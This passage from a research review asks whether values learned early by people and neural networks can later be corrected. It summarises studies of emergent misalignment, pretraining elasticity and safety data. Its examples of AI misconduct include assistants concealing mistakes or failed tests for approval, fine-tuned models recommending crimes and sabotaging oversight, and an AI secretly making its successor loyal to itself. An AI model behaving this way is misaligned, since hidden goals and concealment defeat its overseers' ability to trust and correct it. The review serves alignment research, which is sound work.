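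Events in infancy had almost no weight. The weights were highest between the ages of 14 and 24, and an event at about 18 counted nearly three times as much as one later in life. After that peak, the weights fell gradually, reaching zero only around age 60. At a ratio of three to one, canceling 5 one-sided years at the peak would take about 15 later years that were equally one-sided in the opposite direction.

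White Americans born in 1952 are an example of such a reversal. They grew up while Kennedy and Johnson were popular, and in the model they were most strongly Democratic in 1968. Roughly 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events then neutralised that preference. Even so, their support for Democrats in presidential elections stayed 5 to 10 points above that of white voters born in 1968, who grew up under Carter, Reagan and the first President Bush.

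The model is weaker evidence of reversibility than this example suggests, because a running total assumes that opposite events can cancel each other. The surveys also mostly sampled different people each time, so they do not directly show individuals changing their minds. The effect was less than half as large among minority voters as among white voters. Party preference is also not itself a value, since people with the same priorities can disagree about which party serves them better.

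These results also count against a simple version of the learning account, in which earlier experience reduces the effect of later experience. If that were right, the first political events in a person's life should matter most, but events before age 14 generally had little influence. Young children may not understand politics well enough to learn much from it. Parents can still influence a child's later party preference, but this model does not measure that influence. People seem to be most open to influence from political events well after early childhood.

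### How much do adults change?

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. A person who gives a new answer in the second interview may have changed their mind, misread the question or been in an unusual mood. The third answer should match the second if the change is lasting, but is equally likely to match the first or the second if the change is a temporary fluctuation.

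For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether abortion should be legal after rape. Between the first two interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact, 147 did, only 18 more. That excess understates the number of real changes, because some of the 129 might really have changed their minds too. If everyone who had really changed kept the new answer, they would have numbered about 37, still less than 2% of the sample.

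Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures. Even on the measures that changed most, they estimated that no more than 5% of the sample had changed lastingly. However, their method would not count it as change if a major event moved everyone's opinion in the same direction by the same amount.

The evidence for greater openness in youth was mixed. Of the 108 measures with some lasting change, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. On most of these, including trust in other people and general political views, younger adults changed more, and some measures showed no evidence of lasting change after age 30. On eight, such as views on whether ageing parents should live with their children, older adults changed more, perhaps because the issue had become relevant to them. The survey included only adults, so it missed much of the stage when Ghitza and colleagues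 found political events to be most influential.

Four years may be too short to detect slow change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six longer-running surveys and found evidence of both early influence and continued change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) summarises Lersch's results: a model with lasting change fitted 297 of 428 measures best. The average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, a person who kept moving in the same direction for 40 years would change by only 0.28 standard deviations.

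Edelmann and colleagues then compared the amount of change within individuals with the stable differences between them:

share due to change = variation from change within people ÷ (variation from change within people + variation from stable differences between people)

They calculated this share for 609 measures from seven surveys in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. The median was 9.4% and the maximum 26%. The measures that most resemble values, such as religious identity, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties, were among the most stable. Confidence in particular leaders and satisfaction with life changed relatively often.

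The stable differences that make up the other 90% include the effects of everything that happened before a person's first interview, not only in childhood. If someone joined a survey at 60, a change of values at 35 would count as a stable difference.

### What makes adult values stable?

Adults often choose friends, jobs and news sources that suit the values they already have. Low rates of value change in ordinary life therefore don't show how much adults could change in very different surroundings. Changes after major life events are also hard to interpret, because people with particular values may seek those events out.

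For example, Edelmann and colleagues describe research estimating that completing a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifts people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with having no college degree. That is nearly three times the average change Lersch found over a decade. But people already inclined to question moral rules may be more likely to choose such a degree.

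Edelmann and colleagues also found that, on more than 80% of the American measures, attitudes changed less in college graduates than in other adults. They suggest that college makes people's attitudes more settled. If so, a particular experience, and not just age, can reduce openness. Self-selection could again explain the difference, because graduates may have had firmer opinions before they enrolled.

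The best-supported conclusion is that political attitudes become less open to change after early adulthood but keep changing at a low rate. The same political events seem to affect young adults more, which does not fit well with a constant rate of change throughout life. A period of openness that closes completely is also hard to reconcile with the evidence, because political events still influence voters in their fifties and most of the attitudes Lersch studied show small but lasting changes. Some research has even found that people become easier to persuade again in old age. Cultural identity may follow a similar pattern, although the evidence is weaker and less consistent. Researchers do not yet know whether responsive care that begins in later childhood could have the same effect on concern for others as care that begins before age three.

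## What does each account predict about correcting values learned early?

Suppose a language model first trains on text in which assistants hide their mistakes whenever that wins approval, then on text in which assistants admit them. Whether the second stage can make the model honest depends on why early learning lasts, and different explanations lead to different predictions. These explanations were developed for image networks, game-playing agents, brains and voters, so the predictions below about values in language models are extrapolations.

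### Seven predictions

Each row of the table applies one account to a model or person who first acquires a bad value and then gets good training.

| Account | Does order matter, or only amount? | Is more good data enough? | Does a higher learning rate or a reset help? | Should a trace remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature entrenchment | Order, if later learning builds on the bad value | Not if much depends on that value | Yes, but it may damage later skills | Yes, mainly in early layers |
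| Pathway competition | Order | Only if the old value gives wrong answers on it | A high rate can help in deep networks | Yes, the old pathway stays in use |
| Primacy bias | Order, especially if early data are heavily repeated | Not after heavy repetition | A reset helps if the stored data reward good behaviour | Yes, until a reset |
| Loss of plasticity | Only the amount of earlier training | Less and less as training goes on | A reset helps, but a higher rate may not | No specific trace |
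| Maturational brakes | Order, because age matters | Not once the period has closed | Yes, if it releases the brake | Probably |
| Missing expected experience | Order, because the experience must come in time | Only while the missing ability can still form | More plasticity may help, but there is nothing harmful to reset | A gap, not a trace |
| Impressionable years | Both | Yes, but it takes more of it later in life | A higher rate would give late experience more weight | A weak leaning, until later experience cancels it |

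On the competition account, the choice of good examples matters more than their number. A model that has learned to say whatever wins approval will already tell the truth when the truth is welcome, so examples of welcome truths produce almost no error and teach it little, however many there are. The useful examples are those in which admitting a mistake loses the model approval, because there the old value leads to the wrong answer.

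If correction is slow because the model has lost plasticity, the content of the early training doesn't matter. A model that started with good values and trained for just as long would be equally slow to adopt bad ones. Slow correction alone would therefore not show that a bad value is entrenched.

Several accounts predict that a higher learning rate would help correct values learned early, but it wouldn't target only those values, so it may also erase useful skills. Lyle and colleagues also found that high rates made training much less stable in reinforcement learning than in image classification.

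### Does the model need new features or a new use for old ones?

The main uncertainty is whether good values require features that the model never formed. The networks of Achille and colleagues recovered from early training on upside-down images and permuted labels, which only required them to use existing features in a new way. They did not recover from early training on blurred images.

Learning honesty seems closer to relearning labels than to recovering from blur. To hide a mistake well, a model has to represent what went wrong, what the user believes and how the user would react to the truth. An honest model needs the same information but uses it differently, so good training should be able to correct a dishonest one. Compassion might be harder to teach to a model whose training text never described anyone noticing another person's distress. Rewarding such a model for kindness would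 achieve little until it could recognise when kindness was needed.

Language models probably have most of the features needed to correct a value, because predicting text by many authors involves modelling both honest and dishonest people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on a related hypothesis, that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and post-training builds the assistant from some of them. If that is right, correcting a value mostly means selecting a different persona, which should be easy if pretraining included a suitable one. But the paper also reports that examples of good values changed a model's priorities more when they appeared throughout pretraining than only at the end, so having suitable features may not be enough.

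The image network may also be a poor guide to language models because it gets constant correction. When the correct labels return, its old names keep producing errors, and training corrects them. Corrective training for a language model covers only some of the situations in which its old value could affect its choices, and the value may survive in the rest.

Plantinga and colleagues expect high-level features to be easier to revise because few other computations depend on them. By the same reasoning, even an abstract value could become hard to revise if enough later learning depends on it. For example, if a model learned most of its programming skill while being rewarded for concealing failed tests, the skill and the concealment might be hard to separate.

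The flipped-image comparison still seems the better starting assumption for most values in language models. The most likely exceptions are values that depend on experience missing from the training text, and bad values that useful skills have come to rely on.

### The same distinction in people

Human vision has examples of both cases. Achille and colleagues note that adults adapt quickly when their whole visual field is turned upside down, but that people who had cataracts in early childhood may not regain normal sharpness after surgery. The adults only have to use their existing vision in a new way, whereas an early cataract can prevent normal vision from developing.

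Severe early deprivation may be more like the cataract. A child who shares a caregiver with eleven others has little chance to learn how one person comforts another. If concern for others depends on abilities that develop through individual care, teaching the child rules about kindness will not be enough, and the child will need experiences that build those abilities. Foster care in Bucharest and the gentle young companions of Harlow's isolated monkeys both provided such experiences, and both helped, so the missing abilities may be able to form later than a strict critical period would allow.

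Political attitudes are more like inverted vision, because a voter who changes party still understands taxes, schools and wars but weighs them differently. Enough contrary experience should therefore be able to correct such attitudes. This fits the model of Ghitza and colleagues, in which later events can cancel earlier ones.

Attitudes can become entrenched too, if people build their lives around them. Someone who grew up in a religion may have chosen a spouse, friends and a career partly because of it, and giving it up would disrupt all three. This could help explain why religious identity was among the most stable measures in the surveys that Edelmann and colleagues analysed. Entrenchment differs from a sensitive period because the difficulty comes from what the person has built since learning the religion, not from the age at which they learned it.

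### The argument for teaching values from the start

If later learning can entrench bad values, it might also protect good ones. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose using this effect deliberately. They argue that because developers usually teach a model its abilities before its values, the values form only a thin layer, which users can bypass with clever prompts and further fine-tuning can accidentally damage. They suggest that by the time post-training starts, it may already be too late to instil values deeply.

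Their alternative, "model raising", would rewrite the pretraining text in five ways. It would present everything from the perspective of a single "I", describe information as part of that character's experience, place the character in social situations, progress from simple to complex material, and express good values from the first token. Instead of the plain text of *Moby Dick*, for instance, the model would read an account by someone reading it. An existing language model would do the rewriting in a protected setting. The new model would learn its knowledge and values together, which Aydin and colleagues expect would make them hard to separate.

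The paper offers no experiments, and its claim about a closing window is essentially that values have a critical period. The table-completion experiments in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* slightly support its proposed order, because starting with a more complex table did harm but starting with a simpler one did not. This is far from showing that simple moral lessons should come before difficult ones.

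Model raising could also entrench mistakes. If the rewriting model has a subtly bad value, the new model would learn it too, and the developer would find it harder to remove. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that a model raised this way might not adapt easily to very different objectives, but they see this mainly as a commercial drawback. It is also a safety problem if the developers chose the wrong values or expressed them badly.

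### Is it the order or the quantity?

A rewritten corpus would contain far more text about values than an ordinary one, and that alone might improve the model. An experiment on data order shows how difficult it is to separate this effect from the effect of timing. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. The first half of training used either English or other material (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half used mostly English for all models. The models that started with other material finished with a higher loss on English, which suggests that the early data had a lasting effect.

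However, the models that started with English also read at least twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng report that learning had largely leveled off by the end of each half, which makes the amount of English a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Their remedy was to replace 30% of the updates throughout training with samples of English. This improved the final results, but it gave the models more English as well as earlier English, so either could explain the improvement.

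Size mattered in simpler image networks, which trained first on images with random labels and then mostly on images with correct ones. The early training made small networks less accurate but made almost no difference to sufficiently wide ones. Small networks reused many of the units that had been most active in the first stage, while wider networks generally relied more on other units. If values behave similarly, a large model might learn good values easily but leave much of what supported the bad ones in place. This is uncertain because the gap persisted at all three sizes of language model, although the larger models also had more training data.

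Some experiments on safety training suggest that late data can have more influence than early data, which is not what model raising would predict. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI had larger effects on a pretrained model when it came near the end of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the same safety text protected a model's refusals better when it came last.

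### Can anyone inspect values taught by example?

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, also object that if a model absorbs its values implicitly, it is unclear how anyone could check them. Aydin and colleagues answer a related worry by arguing that children can become decent people without being able to recite rules. That may be true, but a developer still needs to know whether the model has learned the intended values, especially if whatever it has learned will be hard to change.

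Drechsler and Plump propose stating some values as explicit rules in order of priority. A program finds the highest priority at which two possible actions differ, and ranks the one that breaks fewer rules at that priority higher. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying breaks only the rule about truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying higher but records that it breaks a rule. If the actions tie at every priority, the program reports the choice as undecided. Some rules can also be absolute.

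This makes the intended values easy to inspect and change, but the program depends on a correct description of each situation. It will approve manipulation that is wrongly described as honest persuasion. The rules also cannot show whether the model itself has learned the values, because they apply only to proposed actions. Drechsler and Plump accept that verifying a large language model's internal workings is unrealistic with current techniques.

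### An experiment to separate the accounts

The closest existing experiment is by Minder and colleagues, who gave models the same examples of good values at different stages and then identical post-training. To test correction, an experimenter would need to train in bad values first and vary the amount of that training separately from its timing.

For example, the experimenter could train copies of a model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Four groups of copies would train on text in which assistants hide their mistakes. Each group would get either 0.1 billion or 1 billion tokens of this text, mixed in either during the first 20 billion tokens of training or between 60 and 80 billion. A control group would get neutral text instead. Every group would then train on the same corrective examples in the same order.

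The early groups would have 80 billion tokens of training in which to forget the bad text before the correction, but the late groups would have only 20 billion. The experimenter should also correct copies of the early groups at 40 billion tokens, so that they too have a gap of 20 billion. Those copies will have had less training overall, so they need their own controls, just as kittens examined at different ages do.

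The first measurement is behaviour: how often each model hides a mistake in unfamiliar situations where honesty costs approval, compared with the control. The second is how quickly the corrected model relearns the bad value:

savings = 1 − (updates the corrected model needs ÷ updates the control needs)

If the corrected model needs 860 updates to start hiding mistakes again and the control needs 1,000, relearning took 14% fewer updates, about the advantage that Plantinga and colleagues found for a forgotten language. A second control should learn and unlearn a different bad habit, to test whether any such history makes a model learn to hide mistakes faster.

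The third measurement tests for internal traces. A simple classifier could test whether each layer contains information about concealment, but an honest model would also contain this information because it needs to recognise concealment in others. The experimenter should therefore swap layers between the corrected model and the control, and check whether the faster relearning transfers with the swapped layers.

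The accounts predict different results, though some need an extra condition:

| Account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Feature entrenchment | Early groups are harder to correct, relearn the bad value faster and keep traces in their early layers. If values only reuse existing features, timing makes little difference |
| Pathway competition | Early groups behave well on cases like the corrective examples but fail where honesty and approval conflict. Training on such conflicts removes the difference |
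| Primacy bias | Timing matters little if the model reads the bad text once, but many early repetitions do lasting harm. A fresh model given all the same data, shuffled, does well |
| Loss of plasticity | Early and late groups are equally slow to correct after equal training, and equally slow to learn an unrelated task. Copies corrected at 40 billion tokens learn faster |
| Maturational brakes | Timing has no effect at a constant learning rate. An effect appears if the rate falls during training, and shrinks if the rate rises again for the correction |
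| Missing expected experience | An extra group that never reads about anyone admitting a mistake is hard to correct, even without bad examples, but does not relearn concealment unusually fast |
| Impressionable years | Bad text in the middle of training, once the model understands it, has the most influence. Enough later good text cancels it |

If only quantity matters, the groups that read more bad text will be harder to correct, whether they read it early or late. If recent data matter most, the groups that read the bad text late will start out worse, but making the interval between the bad text and correction the same for every group should remove most of the difference between early and late groups.

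Another result supports treating the middle of training as its own group. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion weights was safest in ordinary use when its safety training began partway through pretraining. This loosely resembles the pattern in voters, but the model was taught good behaviour, and nobody then tried to correct a bad value.

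More than one account could be right, and different measurements may support different accounts. A model could behave exactly like the control after correction and still show savings of 14%. Its developer would have corrected the behaviour, but later fine-tuning on bad examples could restore the old value sooner than the same training would instil it in a model that had never held it.

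## How easily does later training change a language model's values?

A few thousand examples at the end of training can make a language model give malicious answers on subjects the examples didn't cover, and a few hundred more can undo the change. Other experiments suggest that fine-tuned models easily revert towards what they learned in pretraining. These findings are compatible if late training mainly changes which existing tendencies a model acts on, rather than the tendencies themselves.

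### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that the effect does not depend on code. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

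The loss of safety training during fine-tuning cannot fully explain the model's misalignment, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that are easier to interpret. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. One component, which they call a "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This fits the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects among them. Emergent misalignment also seems more like the image networks' permuted labels than like blur, because the model seems to be using existing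 features in a new way.

Later training can change a model's values a lot. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. The better of two methods for restoring honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above its original level, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned, so repairing one value evidently does not repair all the others.

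### Which models are susceptible?

Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Other researchers have produced it in much smaller models, so the result probably depends on the training data and on how consistent the effect has to be to count.

The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training at that point avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the improvement on the task. Lowering the learning rate reduced misalignment by 76.5% and kept 97.7% of task performance.

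Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also varied how the learning rate changed during training, but found no run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. A lower rate may therefore help mainly because the model trains less thoroughly. They could also predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. Earlier learning seems to influence which answers become misaligned.

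### How fast can a misaligned model recover?

Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Betley and colleagues had used 30 times as many examples to cause it. Even good examples unrelated to alignment could restore good behaviour.

This is impressive, but a model can do well on their main score and still have bad values, because the score counts only answers that are malicious or that promote illegal or unethical acts. Models they trained to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on this score, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

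In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether recovery lasts. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and sound financial advice, using 6,000 questions with both kinds of answer. Misaligned behaviour dropped sharply within 40 sound examples. The model then stayed aligned even when trained on the risky advice again.

The immunity was an artefact of answer length. The sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, further risky advice could misalign the model again. According to the paper's abstract, rapid recovery largely disappeared after the matching, but the results section still describes rapid recovery. The figure of 40 examples is therefore unreliable, and the result of Wang and colleagues needs the same check for length.

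Rao and colleagues also froze the model's original weights and trained only a small set of additional ones. The original weights still stored everything the model had learned before the experiment, which may have made recovery easier.

All these experiments tested an easy kind of correction, in which a model that had behaved well for a long time picked up a bad tendency from brief fine-tuning and then returned to its earlier behaviour. A bad value learned early in pretraining could be harder to correct, because the model might have no earlier good behaviour to return to, and much of what it learned later might depend on that value.

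### Why might a model return to its pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that pretraining usually influences a model's behaviour more than alignment training does because it uses much more data. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A file can be shorter if common sequences have short codes and rare ones have long codes. The ideal length depends on the probability that the model gives the text:

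code length in bits = −log₂(probability)

A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one that it gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, so training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by giving priority to the largest dataset.

Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller set of new data. If *k* is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, then adding new data changes compression of the two sets in roughly this proportion:

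change for alignment data ≈ constant × *k* × change for pretraining data

If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, the ratio *k* is 10,000, and later fine-tuning should disturb what the model learned from the alignment data thousands of times more than what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring, the alignment data, much further.

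### What does the theory assume?

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. Its formula includes the datasets' sizes but not their order, so the result would be the same if alignment came first and pretraining last. The theorem therefore cannot show that a value is hard to change because the model learned it early.

In real training, the order of the data can matter more than the amount. Plantinga and colleagues trained speech networks on German and then on French for less than half as long, and the networks lost almost all their usable German. If only the amount of training mattered, they would have kept it.

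The derivation also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the Pareto assumption is the theory's main limitation. The independence assumption is doubtful too, since pretraining text contains many examples of helpful, honest and polite conversation.

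The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the change. Its formula subtracts code length from a constant, so a higher result should mean better compression, but the text says a lower result does. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the alignment data are affected more strongly, but not that compression gets worse.

### Testing resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues also tested elasticity in experiments. They first looked for resistance, meaning that a model is harder to move away from its pretraining than back towards it. They fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved a copy of each after every third of the data. Then they trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

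Moving backwards produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by up to about 30% with general instructions and by 0.3% to 17% with safety data. However, the two directions used different answers as targets. If the earlier copies gave simpler answers, those would be easier for any model to imitate, whether or not it was being pulled back towards pretraining.

The other experiments tested for rebound, in which a model with more alignment training loses the effects of that training faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 and 7 billion weights on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity fell faster when they trained on a few negative ones, and then the decline slowed. The pattern was the same when safe and unsafe conversations replaced the reviews.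 Rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

Something other than a pull towards pretraining might explain this. The work on catastrophic overtraining showed that longer pretraining can also make a model easier to disrupt in any direction. And a model that had just learned to write only positive reviews had more room to become negative.

The models still rebounded when the researchers reversed the order, training them on negative reviews first and positive ones second. If the same is true of values, a bad tendency acquired in late fine-tuning should be as easy to lose as a good one, which is consistent with the quick recovery from emergent misalignment. Elasticity is a poorer explanation of how the misalignment arises, because a pretrained model imitates many kinds of people, and most of them would not recommend committing crimes.

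### Does ordinary fine-tuning pull a model back?

Training on negative reviews directly opposes what a model has just learned. A better test of elasticity is whether a model returns to its pretrained behaviour during training that has nothing to do with its values. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,000 harmless instructions in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). When the instructions were chosen at random, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% in a Llama model.

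The shares rose only to 5.8% and 4.9% when Bach and colleagues chose examples with moderate gradients, which produce moderate changes to the weights. Examples with large gradients did the most harm. They also left the models' answers closer to those of the pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts.

The shift was far from a full return, at least in the Llama model. On a measure where 0 means identical predictions, even the models trained on examples with large gradients gave these results:

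| Model | Distance from pretrained version | Distance from aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The Llama model was still much closer to its aligned version. Bach and colleagues checked whether examples with larger gradients pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. They found modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers. The examples with large gradients differed from the models' usual answers mostly in format, not in ethical content. As in the financial advice experiment, a superficial feature of the data may account for part of an apparent change in values.

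### Does earlier exposure make learning last?

If late learning is easily lost, developers could introduce the same material earlier. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models with 135 million and 1 billion weights. In their main example, they pretrained a model on web text, then trained it on material about music and finally on chemistry. For some models, they also included up to a full copy of the music data in pretraining.

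The smaller models all trained on music data until they stopped improving, and by then they could predict it about equally well. A test straight after this post-training would therefore have shown little difference between them. But after the chemistry training, the models whose pretraining had included the music data retained more of this ability.

These models had also been trained on more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another comparison in which every model was trained on each piece of music data once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage but better after it. This is good evidence that the stage at which a model is trained on the data matters, as well as the amount.

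The paper concludes that the best division of data lies between the two extremes. But it reports that retention kept improving as more data moved into pretraining, so the best choice depends on how much a developer cares about performance before any further fine-tuning.

"Early" here means during pretraining, not after it. The experiment does not compare the beginning of pretraining with the end. Pretraining mixed the music data into web text and so spread them out, while post-training supplied them all together. This spacing could explain some of the benefit.

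### Shared and specialised features

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network that learns three tasks in turn, corresponding to pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning. Some features are shared by all three tasks, which need them at different strengths. Others are specialised, and only the post-training task uses them.

A network of this kind learns strong features first and may never learn weak ones. If post-training data make up a share α of the pretraining mixture, and a specialised feature has strength β in those data, then during pretraining

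effective strength = α × β

Suppose the network learns only features with an effective strength above 0.1. If post-training data make up 2% of the mixture, a feature with β = 10 has an effective strength of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the network learns it. If the mixture contains no post-training data, the feature's effective strength is zero and the network does not learn it.

In this model, post-training cannot create missing specialised features. As in the earlier equations for competing pathways, a feature in a two-layer network grows in proportion to its current strength, so a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. The network has to adapt the shared features instead, and later fine-tuning overwrites them. If the network already has the specialised features, post-training can use them, and later fine-tuning on unrelated data does not change them.

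The mathematics assumes that some features start at exactly zero, which is rare in a real network, so learning them late may be slow but not impossible. The explanation also requires that the later task does not use the specialised features. Chemistry training plausibly doesn't use features specialised for music, but honesty can matter in almost any conversation. Early exposure might therefore protect honesty from training on an unrelated subject, but not from training that rewards lying.

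The same protection could preserve a bad value. If a model formed specialised features for flattering powerful people, later training on good examples that never involved powerful people would leave those features intact.

Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing specialist data into pretraining also immediately improved performance in that field. Both lines of work mainly measure skills or domain knowledge. Feng and colleagues got similar results when the post-training data taught the model to follow instructions. Following instructions is closer to a behavioural tendency, but these results still provide little evidence about what a model prioritises when two goals conflict.

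### Teaching a model to check itself from the start

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) began safety training during pretraining. They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and about every hundred words they inserted a short "safety reflection" that labeled the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. They then added similar labels to the post-training examples, so that the model would check its own answers and stop if they became unsafe. For comparison, they trained another model with the labels only in post-training.

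The model that had seen labels at both stages identified 91.22% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.35% for the model that saw labels only in post-training. However, a slightly smaller share of the answers it flagged were unsafe (94.89%, compared with 97.75%).

Both models kept the habit of checking after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model with labels only in post-training soon lost the habit, while the other model kept it longer. Much of this protection depended on the provider controlling both the fine-tuning and how the model ran. After harmful fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers was 7% with that control and 79.5% without it.

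The comparison does not isolate timing, because the model with labels at both stages also saw far more labels. With one label every hundred words, 100 billion tokens contain several hundred million labels. Li and colleagues attribute the better detection to the wide variety of labelled text, and suggest that labelling only a later part of pretraining might keep much of the benefit in larger models.

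Recognising unsafe text is also an ability, not a value. Stopping after recognising it is closer to a value, because the model leaves its answer unfinished to avoid harm. Li and colleagues found that the model with labels only in post-training more often failed because it mistook unsafe text for safe, so at least part of the improvement came from better recognition.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why good pretraining data may not be enough. They taught small models what drugs do in an invented medical world, including the drugs' harmful effects. They then removed every statement that started from a harmful outcome and named a drug that causes it. In tests of their safeguards, the models still named such drugs 30.6% to 43.2% of the time, because they could work backwards from the harmless facts that remained. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated these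 answers but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Safety reflections reduced the harmful answers to between 2.2% and 7.6% with no loss of accuracy.

### Rigid early values or shallow late ones?

There is fairly strong evidence that values learned late are shallow. Short fine-tuning can replace good behaviour with bad, or the reverse, and even fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's safety. There is much weaker evidence that values learned early are rigid. Ji and colleagues' theory does not account for the order of training, and Feng and colleagues measured knowledge and skills rather than values. Li and colleagues changed the amount of safety data as well as its timing, so timing alone may not explain their results.

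Pretraining may still have a lasting effect on the range of characters a model can imitate. GPT-4o's toxic persona came from features that were already there, and good behaviour after 200 corrective examples does not show that those features have gone. If they remain, the model's priorities could be easy to change in either direction. The features would be a lasting trace of early learning, but they would not amount to a value, because the model would not act on them unless later training or an unusual situation brought them out.

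This could also explain why misaligned models recover so easily, since both the good and the bad character would be available throughout. It does not show whether a preference *between* those characters is harder to reverse if the model learns it near the start of pretraining. To test this, researchers have to give models the same examples of a value at different points in training.

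## Does it matter whether a language model meets values early or late in pretraining?

In three studies published in 2026, researchers trained language models on text about good behaviour at different points in pretraining, with different results. In one, adding the text at the end worked nearly as well as spreading it throughout. In another, the best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. In the third, spreading the text throughout pretraining changed the model's priorities, but adding it at the end did not.

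The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers taught and tested different things. They also provide only limited evidence about whether early values can be corrected, because most of the models' early training was not unusually bad. The exceptions were trained on extra text about badly behaved AI, and one of them was easier to correct than a simple theory of early damage would predict.

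### Documents about well-behaved AI

Ordinary pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Cameron Tice and colleagues suspected that a model could learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. To test this in *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

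They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a tempting bad one. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators.

For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also generated thousands of training documents, such as news articles, lectures and film summaries, in which an AI faces a similar situation. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Either set made up about 1% of a model's training text. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether models applied what they had learned to other situations.

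All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. These are the shares of bad choices on the questions that had matching documents:

| Extra documents | When the model read them | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
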